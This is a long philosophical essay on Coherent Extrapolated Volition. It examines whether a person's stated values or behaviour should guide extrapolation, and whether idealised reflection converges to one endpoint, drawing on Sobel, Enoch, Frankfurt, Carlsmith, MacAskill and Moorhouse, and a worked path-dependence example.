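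### The argument step by step

The complaint is easier to judge as a numbered argument:

1. An extrapolation proposal treats some of what a person does now as error.
2. To do this, it needs a standard that separates her errors from her values.
3. The standard is what she now says she values or wishes to become.
4. Those statements come from the same fallible mind as the behaviour.
5. Extrapolation may go on to revise the statements too.
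6. Either the present person has authority over what counts as her values, or she lacks it.
7. If she has it, her behaviour counts as well as her statements, and a designer may not dismiss it.
8. If she lacks it, her wishes about herself cannot license the extrapolation.

If every step holds, a designer cannot use a person's stated values to overrule what she does.

The proposal treats some behaviour as error (step 1), since otherwise an AI would hand Fred the empty box. A critic also cannot avoid the need for a standard (step 2) by accepting whatever a person does or feels. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics*, a 2006 blog post, argues against a form of relativism in which an act is wrong for you simply because you disapprove of it. If that were true, everyone would be infallible about their own morality, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless. Treating all behaviour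 as a correct guide to a person's values would have the same result.

The claim that the standard is what a person now says (step 3) describes CEV only roughly. Yudkowsky does rely on present wishes. He remarks that a programmer could apply the name "volition-extrapolating" to a process that swaps Fred for a potted plant and decodes its waving leaves, and his only complaint is that Fred would object. But in the murder story, the observer reads the principle and the hope directly from Fred's mind rather than relying on what Fred says. He expects the hope to survive even after Fred learns that the "celestial being of pure energy" he wants to become is a myth. Reading Fred's mind gives better evidence than interviewing him, which matters because experiments have found that people's stated moral views can be unstable. Still, a critic can replace "says" with "wishes" and keep the rest of the argument.

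The fact that the wishes and the behaviour come from one fallible mind (step 4) shows very little, since the same mind can add up a bill wrongly and find the mistake on a second look. Extrapolation may also revise the wishes it started from (step 5), but they can still be a useful starting point, just as a bad map can get someone to a shop that sells good ones. Both comparisons assume there is a right answer, though, and it is not obvious that there is one about a person's values.

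The argument is weakest in steps 6 to 8, where it offers only a choice between full authority and none. A patient decides whether an operation is worth the risk, but not where the surgeon should cut. Likewise, Fred can be the authority on whether he wants a diamond without being the authority on where it is. Authority can also be greater for some purposes than for others. Yudkowsky suggests that it should be easier for people's remote future selves to forbid things than to command them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. By this rule, which he makes provisional later in the essay, stopping Fred from killing Steve would require less justification than pushing Fred into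 something new.

So the argument fails as it stands, but a critic can repair it by asking how much authority to give Fred's hope of hating nobody and how much to give his present hatred of Steve. If the hope outranks the hatred, there must be a reason. The hope itself is not a neutral reason, just as the hatred would not be a neutral reason for the opposite ranking.

### Mistakes about the facts

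When a person is wrong about the facts, her own aims give the reason for correcting her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple, non-conscious robot made by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. A friend can tell him the truth without judging which of his desires are good.

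David Enoch doubts that people who ground value in desire are entitled to idealise desires at all. His targets in *Why Idealize?* (2005) include subjectivism about well-being, the view that things are good for a person because she desires them. Most subjectivists count only the desires she would have if she were better informed. Enoch compares this to putting a new battery in a watch, which makes sense because the watch is meant to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would make no difference. Subjectivists believe that desires make things good, so Enoch thinks they have no reason to improve the desires first, unless they are tacitly relying on a good that exists independently of desire. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) sets out this objection and tries to answer it.

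Subjectivists could say that informed desires give more plausible answers. Enoch replies that one could construct many theories to fit those answers, and that a theory needs something more in its favour. He allows that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value is in a better position. His challenge applies to CEV too. If nothing beyond Fred's psychology makes his values correct, it is unclear why a better-informed Fred should outrank the actual one.

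Sobel answers that the facts in question are ordinary facts about the options. His example is a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first. They want her to respond to what each flavour really tastes like, and they need no view about which one she ought to like. Similarly, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel argues that, in a sense, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, not as it would really be. A subjectivist therefore has a reason to prefer informed desires without believing in any independent good.

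Enoch maintained the charge in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. CEV illustrates this, since Sobel's answer supports the clause "knew more" but not "were more the people we wished we were". Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would involve. Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, wanted the ideal chooser to have a forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual". If Fred pictured the killing that vividly, he might recoil from it, and the observer could then stop him on Sobel's grounds. But he might instead look forward to it more, and then only his hopes about himself would count against the plan. Sobel offers no reason to rank those hopes above the hatred. He mentions Michael Smith's argument that Humean theories, which base reasons on desires,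 cannot explain why a desire about one's desires should override a stronger desire.

### Whether learning serves goals or replaces them

Correcting someone's beliefs may change her goals. Kruel, in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that the methods people adopt to reach their goals alter and delete those goals. A hunter-gatherer who sets out to become a better hunter and feed his tribe might end up wanting to eliminate poverty in a distant country. Kruel asks how much of the new goal comes from pursuing the old one and how much is a side effect of the methods. He also uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Someone inclined to cooperate might study game theory and start betraying the other player. Kruel wonders whether this helps the player reach his original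 goal or replaces it with a supposedly better one.

Kruel also observes that people would not watch a film they already knew, and suggests that an extrapolated self would likewise lose interest in whatever it had learned. One commenter replies that in CEV the extrapolated self says what its slower, more ignorant earlier self should want, rather than what it wants now. The commenter notes that people often recommend films they don't want to see again.

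This answer works for films, but not for the hunter. If his successor no longer cares about the hunt, the successor's advice will reflect the values he has acquired since. A designer could tell the successor to advise by the hunter's original goals, but she would need to know those goals already, and extrapolation was supposed to reveal them.

Another commenter has a better reply to the game theory example. If the player cooperated because he didn't want to harm the other person, no theorem gives him a reason to stop. Learning game theory would change his mind only if he found a better way to get what he already wants, or misread it as an instruction to defect. One could similarly say that the hunter cared about hungry people all along and has now heard of more of them. But perhaps he cared about his own tribe. While he knew nobody else, either concern would have led him to act the same way,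 and there may have been no fact about which he had.

Carlsmith gives the case of a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic, yet regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might now call this brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that the book had shown her a more compelling way to live. A commenter on *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought* points out that speaking of "learning" about something implies a fact that one's beliefs are approaching. The altruist's change of mind doesn't establish that such a fact about her values exists. Kruel's examples don't rule out such a fact either, so they support caution about extrapolation more than they refute it.

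### Whether errors can be told from values at all

Goetz argues in *Ethics is not geometry* that no principled line separates a person's values from his errors. Suppose an observer writes down a utility function based on a man's interview answers, then sees him repeatedly depart from it in the same direction. The observer could call this a bias, or he could say that the man's beliefs and ways of reasoning together implement a preference that the beliefs alone leave out.

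Goetz tells an allegedly true story about a psychology professor who paced while teaching a class on conditioning. His students looked interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving his whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when the students asked why he stood there. His beliefs gave him no reason to stand there, but doing so got him an attentive audience. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the professor had a bias towards the left, a preference for attention, or a preference that became a bias when he kept up the habit with the next class.

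If people's real preferences are for what they enjoy, whatever evolutionary purpose the enjoyment served, then couples who use contraception are not making a mistake about sex, and few people think they are. But Goetz points out that a taste for fat, sugar and salt would then also be a true value, as would a dread of friendly robot snakes. If people's present likings were always correct, they could never try to improve themselves. He concludes that a value consists of knowledge, methods of reasoning and environment together, and that changing any of these produces a different value. Extrapolation changes all three, so on his account it produces different values.

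These examples are good evidence against any simple general rule, but they don't show that every case is open. Goetz himself allows that a tendency which distorts judgement in one direction across a wide range of subjects is a bias, and Fred would call his choice of box a mistake as soon as he opened it. Goetz also says that the only preferences anyone can determine unambiguously are those that people implement, which seems to favour behaviour over stated values. But everybody could see what the professor did and his preference was still unclear, so behaviour needs as much interpretation as stated values do.

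A commenter on Goetz's related post *Human errors, human values* suggests using symmetry. If people judge two situations to be exactly analogous, such as the same dilemma with a trolley and with a subway car, any systematic difference in their reactions must be an error. This could expose Fred's rationalisation without reading his brain. He says that Steve must die because Steve hurts people, but he would presumably spare a stranger who hurt people just as much. The test would show that his stated reason is not what moves him, but not whether he should spare Steve or admit that he regards hatred as a sufficient reason to kill.

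### Desires about desires

A defender of CEV may answer that Fred has already taken sides, since he wants to be rid of hatred. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of how this could matter. It describes an addict who craves a drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. By siding with that desire, the addict makes it more truly his own, and when the craving wins, it moves him almost as an outside force would. On this account, Fred's hope of losing his hatred would be part of who he is, while the hatred would be something that happens to him.

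Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it just adds another desire to the conflict. If its authority comes from a third desire that endorses it, the third needs a fourth, and the regress has no obvious end. Watson preferred to distinguish what a person merely wants from what she judges to be worth doing. This distinction also counts against Fred's plan, given his belief about hatred. But Fred's judgement came from his upbringing and temperament, as his hatred did, so the critic will also ask what gives the judgement its authority.

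Frankfurt later compared ending the regress to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it twice may stop because she is confident that further checks would give the same result, and stopping then isn't arbitrary. This is a fair reply for a person deciding what to do with her own life, but it is less useful to a designer, because a sum has a correct total whether or not anyone is confident about it.

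Carlsmith develops Watson's point with the example of Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes that she didn't. He asks why the ideal Harriet should keep the wish and lose the desire, when she has both now. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that definitions of an idealised preference also depend on meta-preferences. These definitions typically require rational reflection, full information, enough time and freedom from pressure. Franklin and colleagues argue that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A designer who has such a person reflect calmly has therefore already overruled her view of which preferences are truly hers. They add that a weak meta-preference should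 not automatically override a strong first-order one. This is sensible, but the designer then has to weigh Fred's hope of becoming a celestial being against a hatred strong enough to kill for.

Yudkowsky suspects that people who routinely modified themselves would regard Fred's regret after losing his hatred much like his regret over choosing the wrong box. The comparison fails in one respect, because weakening Fred's scruples could make him regret showing Steve mercy, whereas no accurate information about the boxes could make him regret choosing box B, which contains the diamond.

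There is still a good case for sparing Steve on Fred's behalf. Fred explains the plan by saying that Steve hurts people, and he would hardly need this excuse if he thought hatred was reason enough. His principle already affects how he justifies himself, even while he is breaking it. His hope of hating nobody is also likely to last. However, this evidence is specific to Fred and would not justify ranking everyone's ideals above their conduct.

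### A creed worse than the conduct

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is an example of someone who acts better than he believes he should. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery and thinks this wrongs Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two armed men hunting runaways, he lies to protect Jim. He thinks he lied out of weakness. Later he tries to pray to stop being the kind of boy he is, and he writes a letter revealing where Jim is. Then he tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it.

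The same signs that favoured mercy in Fred's case would lead Huck to betray Jim. Huck's creed is a stated value, his wish to be a better boy is a meta-preference, and he regards protecting Jim as a lapse. If a designer gave Huck more self-control, or made him more like the person he wishes to be, he might well send Jim back to slavery.

Correcting Huck's factual beliefs may save Jim. Huck's creed depends partly on a belief about what God will punish, and a better-informed Huck might give up both. But another boy might expect no punishment and have no false beliefs about Jim. He thinks loyalty to his own people comes first, and he despises his sympathy for anyone else. More information might not change his mind. He might change if he grew up in Jim's company, as CEV's clause about growing up together would allow, but he would regard that change as corruption.

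The observer could instead treat Huck's sympathy as the better evidence. Like the professor, Huck may have responded to something that his stated beliefs don't reflect. He has spent weeks on a raft with Jim and knows him as a friend. Most readers will find this convincing, but they already believe slavery is wrong. An observer who shared Huck's stated beliefs would call the lie a failure of nerve, just as Huck does.

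Fred's case counts against always trusting behaviour, and Huck's against always trusting stated values. An observer who judges both cases correctly is probably relying on his own conviction that murder and slavery are wrong. That conviction is sound, but CEV was supposed to spare its programmers from having to write their own morality into the AI.

### Adjusting everything together

A more promising reply is that no part of a person has final authority over the rest. In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous, people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two fit. Huck could notice that his creed requires him to betray a friend, and count this against the creed. He could also question his method of reflection if it led him to give up something he cherished. All his wishes and habits would have some authority,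 but none would have complete authority, so we would not have to choose between giving him all of it and giving him none. He could start with poor views, because later revisions might correct them.

Carlsmith's charge of circularity concerns the choice of method. People who seek reflective equilibrium have to decide, for instance, how much weight to give to simple principles and how much to intuitions about cases. Scientists can favour whatever balance tends to find the truth. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no truth about a person's values until the process produces one, so people can't choose a balance for its accuracy.

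Carlsmith considers several ways to choose an idealisation procedure. A designer might look for one that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate, but someone who knew everything would still have to decide between her conflicting ideals. The designer might instead adopt the method the person now favours, as some proposals do. However, she may be torn between methods, or favour one that locks in her present beliefs before she can discover that they are false. A third option is to use the method she would favour once idealised, but this is circular because idealising her already requires a method.

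It doesn't help much to require that people approve of the method that produced their values. A man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing, since it gave him the values he now holds. "Self-ratification is too cheap", as Carlsmith puts it. Extra safeguards don't obviously settle the matter either. Ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step, but one could always ask for a hundred copies and a billion years. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

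The charge is most damaging to the claim that one ideal process defines what a person should value. Carlsmith, who would rather treat idealised selves as advisers, says he does not object to searching for a process that one would be happy to trust over one's present self. Yudkowsky likewise asks only for a satisfactory first procedure that can find a better one. Such a process doesn't have to be the best possible, but a designer still has to rule out any process that would itself cause the person to approve of it.

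A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggests taking small steps, with people deciding after each one whether to take the next. They might begin by removing the risk of extinction or the more destructive kinds of conflict, then decide from that improved position how to go on. This gives some protection against brainwashing, because a person has to agree to each step before it changes her. The commenter accepts that even the simplest steps involve value judgements and can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Huck might agree today to either a month of Sunday school or another month on the raft, but after either one he might no longer be willing to try the other.

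## How the order of reflection changes where it ends

Huck's choice between Sunday school and the raft is a small case of path dependence. A designer who has decided which of Huck's wishes to start from still has to decide how to extrapolate them. Mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which a step-by-step process gives the same result by every route, and these conditions help clarify what an extrapolation proposal has to assume.

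### What a single endpoint requires

We can treat a person's values at one moment as a state, and reflection as a series of permitted steps between states, such as hearing an argument, learning a fact or having an experience. An endpoint is a state that no permitted step changes. The process needs two properties to guarantee that each starting state leads to exactly one endpoint.

Every sequence of changes has to end, because someone who could swing between two views indefinitely might never reach an endpoint.

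Any two routes from the same start must also be able to lead back to a common state, a property called confluence. Suppose one series of steps takes a woman from state x to state y, and another takes her from x to z. Under confluence, she must be able to reach some common state w from both y and z. If y and z are both endpoints, no step changes either of them, so confluence requires them to be the same state.

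Checking confluence directly would mean comparing routes of every length. Newman's lemma, proved by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman in 1942, shows that checking single steps is enough if the process always settles. Whenever two different steps are possible from one state, there must be some way to reach a common state from their results. The proof works backwards from the endpoints. If two long routes split at some state, their first steps can be reconciled by assumption. The states after those steps are closer to the end, so the same reasoning applies to them, and it eventually covers every state because every route is finite.

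With the lemma, a designer would only have to show that a person could later reconcile the effects of any two things they might hear next, instead of comparing whole centuries of reflection. But she would have to show this for every state of mind the person might reach, including ones nobody has yet been in.

The lemma fails if the process might never settle. A woman might waver between equality and liberty, and at any point might commit for good to whichever she currently favours. The two branches of each fork can still meet, because if she wavers instead of committing, she can waver back and then make that commitment. Yet she could end up permanently committed to either value.

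### Two arguments, two endpoints

This example uses invented numbers. A woman starts with a weight of 0.5 on equality and the remaining 0.5 on liberty. Argument A, which favours equality, persuades her only if her weight on equality is at least 0.4, and it then moves that weight halfway to 1. Argument B, which favours liberty, persuades her only if her weight on equality is at most 0.6, and it then moves that weight halfway to 0. The table shows her weight on equality after each hearing, for two programmes that contain the same arguments the same number of times.

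| Programme | Start | After 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| B, A, B, A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If she hears A first, her weight rises to 0.75, and B no longer persuades her. Each time she hears A again, her weight moves closer to 1. If she hears B first, her weight falls to 0.25, where A has no effect, and hearing B again moves it closer to 0. No further arguments can lead from 0.75 and 0.25 to the same weight, so confluence fails at the first step. Her weight approaches 1 or 0 but never reaches it. If she ignores changes smaller than 0.01, she stops at about 0.98 or 0.02, after being persuaded five times.

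She endorses each of these steps because she finds each argument convincing when it changes her rankings. She has no false beliefs, and her rankings change only in response to a new argument. Asking for her consent before each step would therefore not stop the order of the arguments from affecting her final rankings.

In the example, the order of the arguments affects where people end up only if they start between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who starts at 0.7 ends near 1 whatever the order, and someone who starts at 0.3 ends near 0. One case of path dependence therefore doesn't show that all of a person's values are path dependent. Her values may be most sensitive to order on questions where she is already torn.

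If the thresholds were changed so that both arguments always persuaded her, hearing one first could not make her immune to the other. But if she kept hearing A and B alternately, she would never settle, and her weight would end up swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3.

A defender of extrapolation could say that the woman in the example has not reflected enough. Once at 0.75, she could learn that B would have taken her to 0.25 if she had heard it first. She might conclude that neither argument deserved so much influence and return to 0.5. If she did the same after the other programme, both would end at 0.5. But she might also decide that hearing A had let her see what was wrong with B, as converts often do. So more reflection removes the effect of order only if she is disposed to discount the order, or if the designer makes her do so.

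### Facts, moods and experiences

Order matters outside invented examples too, and experimenters have measured its effect on people's moral judgements. Extrapolation also leaves several other choices open, including which facts a person learns when they come to "know more". A human brain cannot hold every fact about the universe, so the AI has to select some. One participant in a forum discussion of CEV imagines hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, which might make him care more about other people, or a hundred stories of people treating each other badly, which might make him care less, though both sets of stories could be true.

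Even if the AI tried to present a balanced selection of stories, the selection would depend on how it sampled them. Stories chosen in proportion to how often such events happen would differ from stories chosen in proportion to how much the events mattered to those involved. Showing only the morally relevant facts would require a view about which facts those are, and another participant in the discussions observes that an AI that already had this view would not need CEV.

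Chance can also influence the result. In 2008, while Yudkowsky was publishing a series of posts on metaethics, a commenter called Marcello objected that there was no particular reason to expect extrapolation to be coherent. He mentioned butterfly effects, in which a tiny initial difference grows into a large one. A person's mood when she heard an argument could affect whether she came to trust it, and therefore everything she concluded afterwards. Yudkowsky answered that an AI should act only where coherence exists. Critics have since replied that this assumes there is substantial coherence for the AI to act on.

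Marcello's comment is a sound reason to doubt that reflection converges, but it does not show that reflection diverges, because different routes can lead to the same endpoint. In the equality example, a woman who starts at 0.9 could hear the arguments in any mood and still reach the same view. Whether moods affect the endpoint depends on how often people are at points where a small influence decides the outcome, and nobody has measured this for long reflection.

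New experiences make reflection diverge more often than moods do, because they can change what a person cares about without any argument. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, considers a scheme in which an AI places a simulated person in many virtual environments, with false memories of how he got there, and records his choices. Dai objects that someone with different life experiences is a different person with different values. If so, the recordings would come from many people, and no single utility function would fit them all. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that anyone who accepts this premise has good reason to give up on finding a person's true utility function.

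Not every experience that changes a person's choices changes his values. If a man tastes mango for the first time and starts buying it, the simplest explanation is that he has found out what it tastes like. War, religious conversion and parenthood are harder to classify, because they often alter the standard he would use to judge whether he had changed for the better.

### No standard way to enlarge a mind

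CEV also asks what people would want if they "thought faster", or had better brains. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned whether this specifies one particular change. He describes an argument with a friend about whether contradictory moral preferences are acceptable. The friend compared having them to accepting as an axiom that 51 is prime. Ngo replied that morality is more like having tastes in food and also preferring that those tastes be consistent, a preference a person might ignore if the tastes are strong enough. The friend then argued that such a contradiction would break the thought processes of a mind running on a far larger brain. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent could still consist of loosely connected parts, as humans do, and that there may be no canonical way to "scale me up".

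Psychologists sometimes compare the mind to a rider, who reasons, on an elephant, which supplies habits and feelings. People who use the image usually identify with the rider, but Ngo suggests identifying with the elephant and treating the rider mainly as a source of rationalisations. On the usual view, improving a person's mind means giving the rider more control, whereas on Ngo's it might mean giving the person finer feelings or a better memory for how things felt. The same person could reach different endpoints depending on which of these improvements she received, even if she heard the same arguments in the same order.

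A defender could propose improving every faculty at once, but would still have to choose how much to improve each one. Doubling someone's memory and doubling her sympathy can't be compared in a common unit, so "improve everything equally" doesn't specify a single way to improve her. Ngo's point is less damaging where different ways of enlarging the faculties lead to the same answer. A much more intelligent Fred would presumably still want the diamond, however the designer had divided the extra capacity. The point is more serious for questions on which feeling and calculation already favour different answers.

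### Nobody can sample every life without bias

A related problem arises for theories that define a person's good, including which of many possible lives would be best for her, by what she would want with full information. Sobel raised four objections to such theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Two of them build on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

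One of his examples is an Amish life. Part of the experience of living it may be not knowing what the alternatives are like. Someone who began it with vivid memories of living as a financier and as a rock musician would not experience what an Amish person ordinarily does.

Sobel considers two ways for the ideal chooser to gain all the experience she needs. In the serial model, she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, so the order affects how she judges each one. Even ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and nothing in the model favours any one of them. In the amnesia model, she forgets each life before she begins the next, so her earlier lives don't influence how she judges it. At the end she recovers her memories and compares the lives.

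Sobel thinks the amnesia model is the more plausible of the two, but he argues that it also fails. Suddenly remembering a life, from a perspective shaped by many other lives, may be very unlike having lived it. The final chooser might find the memory of contentment in a quiet village dull, though it was not dull at the time. The process might also drive her insane. One could require her to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her would break down.

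His other two objections do not depend on amnesia. First, a fully informed person's outlook would keep changing, so there would be an ideal version of her for each moment, and these versions might give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and averaging them requires comparing strengths of preference, the problem Pettigrew faced with Fernando. Second, an ideal adviser who has known far better lives might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as some people think they would be better off dead after a severe brain injury.

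Connie Rosati objected to the same family of theories in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), arguing that what a person can appreciate about a life depends on her character. A timid woman and a bold one would each notice things about a year at sea that the other missed. To appreciate every life fully, the ideal adviser would need incompatible characters. If the designer changes a person's character until she can appreciate every life, it is unclear why the resulting adviser should have authority over the original person.

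In discussions of "personal CEV", the extrapolation of one individual, defenders of CEV have replied to Sobel. They point out that a full-information theory is meant to explain what makes something good for a person, so it needs a plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV is a method for finding out what the person values and can tolerate some error. This reply is effective against Sobel's odder cases, but it assumes that the person already has a preference to find. If she had no settled preference between two lives before the extrapolation began, any preference the method reports between them is not a discovery.

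They also propose replacing the single chooser with a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths. It would appoint some of them as delegates, who would vote on choices and trade with one another. Nobody would need amnesia, because each delegate would follow only one path. Yudkowsky welcomed this model and said that only the available hardware would limit the number of voices. But no delegate would have experienced all the lives under discussion. And if most possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing delegates at random could leave insane delegates deciding the vote. Somebody has to decide which paths deserve seats, which brings back part of the problem the parliament was meant to solve.

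Yudkowsky separately disputes Sobel's claim that a person has to live a life in order to judge it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he does not want that prediction to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather have the AI work out how he would judge future experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he will acquire later. This prevents many of the ways reflection could end in corrupted values. It also gives a person's present self a great deal of power over her later selves, and the case of the woman deciding about an epidural shows that her present values can lead her to misjudge an experience she hasn't had yet. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know how an extrapolated volition could evaluate conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

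Yudkowsky's answer to the worry about being better off dead starts from how people judge changes. They tend to see them as gains or losses from where they stand, and losses typically weigh about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. An adviser used to perfection would therefore see an ordinary life as an enormous loss. But preferences of this kind can already be circular, so Yudkowsky expects any extrapolation to convert them into judgements of the outcomes themselves. The adviser would then recognise improvements to an ordinary life as real gains. This removes one source of bias but does not answer Rosati's objection, because the converted judgements would still be those of someone with a particular character.

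### The case that reflection converges

The proposal to give an AI one idealised value set depends on an assumption its supporters rarely state. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* calls the single-person version the "CEV hypothesis", which says that for a given human H there is some utility function V to which H's values would converge, given the appropriate time and resources for reflection. A stronger version adds that all humans would converge to about the same values.

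The main difficulty is that "appropriate" leaves open whether V must be reached by every suitable course of reflection or by at least one. If one is enough, the hypothesis is true of the woman in the equality example with V close to either extreme. It can identify her values only if every suitable course leads to the same V.

A commenter on the post argues that the values a person endorses on reflection should be coherent, citing theorems and arguments which show, for instance, that someone with circular preferences would pay repeatedly to end up where she began. These arguments bear on what an endpoint looks like, but they do not help to choose between endpoints, since a person who cares almost only about equality can be as coherent as one who cares almost only about liberty.

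Learning about the world could still make people's values more alike. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what happens when someone's picture of the world changes so much that her values no longer refer to anything in it. Its example is an egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure, and a hedonic utilitarian, who cares about everybody's. Both accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so "my one future self" no longer describes anything. The egoist may now see little reason to treat his distant future self differently from a stranger, and move towards the utilitarian. Or he may just as well decide to care only about his present self. The paper describes a spectrum from cases where different values become very similar in the new picture, which it associates with moral realism, to cases where they diverge, which it associates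 with anti-realism. Parfit's argument alone doesn't determine where on that spectrum the egoist belongs.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives more reasons for optimism. Human brains are very similar, and people's moral views have converged a good deal even though modern conditions are extreme compared with those in which humans evolved. People with conflicting values can also negotiate compromises. And many selfish preferences are about how a person's own life goes, so in a large universe they need not conflict with other people's.

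These points support agreement between people more than a unique endpoint for each person. Two people with identical brains could still end up with very different values if they heard the arguments in different orders, just as the woman in the example could have. Negotiation can produce an agreed policy without changing what anyone ultimately values. The record of moral convergence is the most relevant evidence on the list because it involves long periods of argument and experience, but the societies it covers influenced one another throughout.

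### Why small differences may grow

Carlsmith examined the optimistic view again in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He calls robust convergence on reflection a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and a suspiciously convenient one. He challenges it with Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI. Yudkowsky argues that a mind with a wrong belief about the world will make predictions that fail, and that these failures push different minds towards the same beliefs. Nothing similar corrects a goal. Yudkowsky writes that there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning several sets of goals that a mind could settle on and see no reason to revise. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, adds that the first AIs will be messy collections of mechanisms, whose goals will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts.

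Carlsmith asks which part of this argument does not apply to humans, since human minds are also tangled and human reflection is also sensitive to particulars. A defender can reply that humans start much closer to each other than to AIs. Carlsmith accepts this, but asks how close they need to start.

The answer depends on what someone later does with the values. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Any train will take a passenger from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, most moral systems condemn stealing from the poor, but they recommend very different things when taken to the limit. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure,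 and each might consider a universe full of the other's version nearly worthless.

The same reasoning applies to one person over time. A woman who reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion may never have exactly the same values again, perhaps for reasons unrelated to reasoning. If tiny differences in values ruin everything, she should not trust herself next week with the future, let alone a simulated version of herself after a thousand years. Carlsmith says the arguments lead towards this conclusion, but he doesn't accept it. He thinks many people's reflective values would lead to outcomes far better than a universe of paperclips. This view matters for proposals that accept several endpoints.

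William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similarly doubtful view of convergence in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good, and would be motivated to act on it. They give four reasons why today's agreement on such things as health and wealth is weak evidence:

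- Health and wealth are useful for almost any aim. Once technology has supplied them, people who value pleasure and people who value satisfied preferences will want different things.
- People have reasons to conform. Under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.
- People have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot and go ten metres in any direction will still be close together. After a hundred miles they may not be.
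- A lot of agreement is not full agreement. Two moral views might both put curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty at the top of their lists, and still reach a point where a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other.

The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection is at least partly a random walk, which believers in convergence dispute. If the ground sloped towards one valley, the walkers would meet again after a hundred miles. So the comparison shows that closeness now is poor evidence of closeness later, but not that people will move apart.

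MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that past moral progress reveals such a slope, because people shaped by modern values will naturally see history as a movement towards better ones. They add that a utilitarian who counts total wellbeing could find a good deal of regress. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people to enjoy its prosperity. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, killed more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Someone who rejects this utilitarian's priorities can still accept that whether history has converged on the right values depends on the values used to judge it.

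Superintelligent advisers could remove factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning, and Forethought expects them to give people an enormous capacity to reflect. Each person might run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of subjective years, from different starting points and by different methods. People could then measure path dependence. If nearly all of a person's simulated selves agreed, that would be excellent evidence that the person's reflection had one endpoint. If they disagreed, the advisers could say how widely, but the person would still have to choose which endpoint to accept.

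MacAskill and Moorhouse expect reflection to lead people to different views, because of what they call "free parameters". If there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes, even two people who have become classical utilitarians must still settle what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The idealising procedure has free parameters of its own. Someone reflecting has to decide whether and how to resolve contradictions in her preferences. She also has to balance intuitions against principles, as in reflective equilibrium, and decide which arguments to find persuasive and how far she is willing to move from her starting views.

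These choices about procedure are the more serious problem for extrapolating a single person's values. Two people who disagree about pleasure because they began with different tastes could each still have a unique endpoint. But if a person's present wishes do not determine how she should reflect, several procedures are permissible, and she may have several endpoints. She could instead adopt an objectively correct procedure, if there is one, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would fit poorly with subjectivism, since people usually become subjectivists because they are suspicious of objective correctness in ethics.

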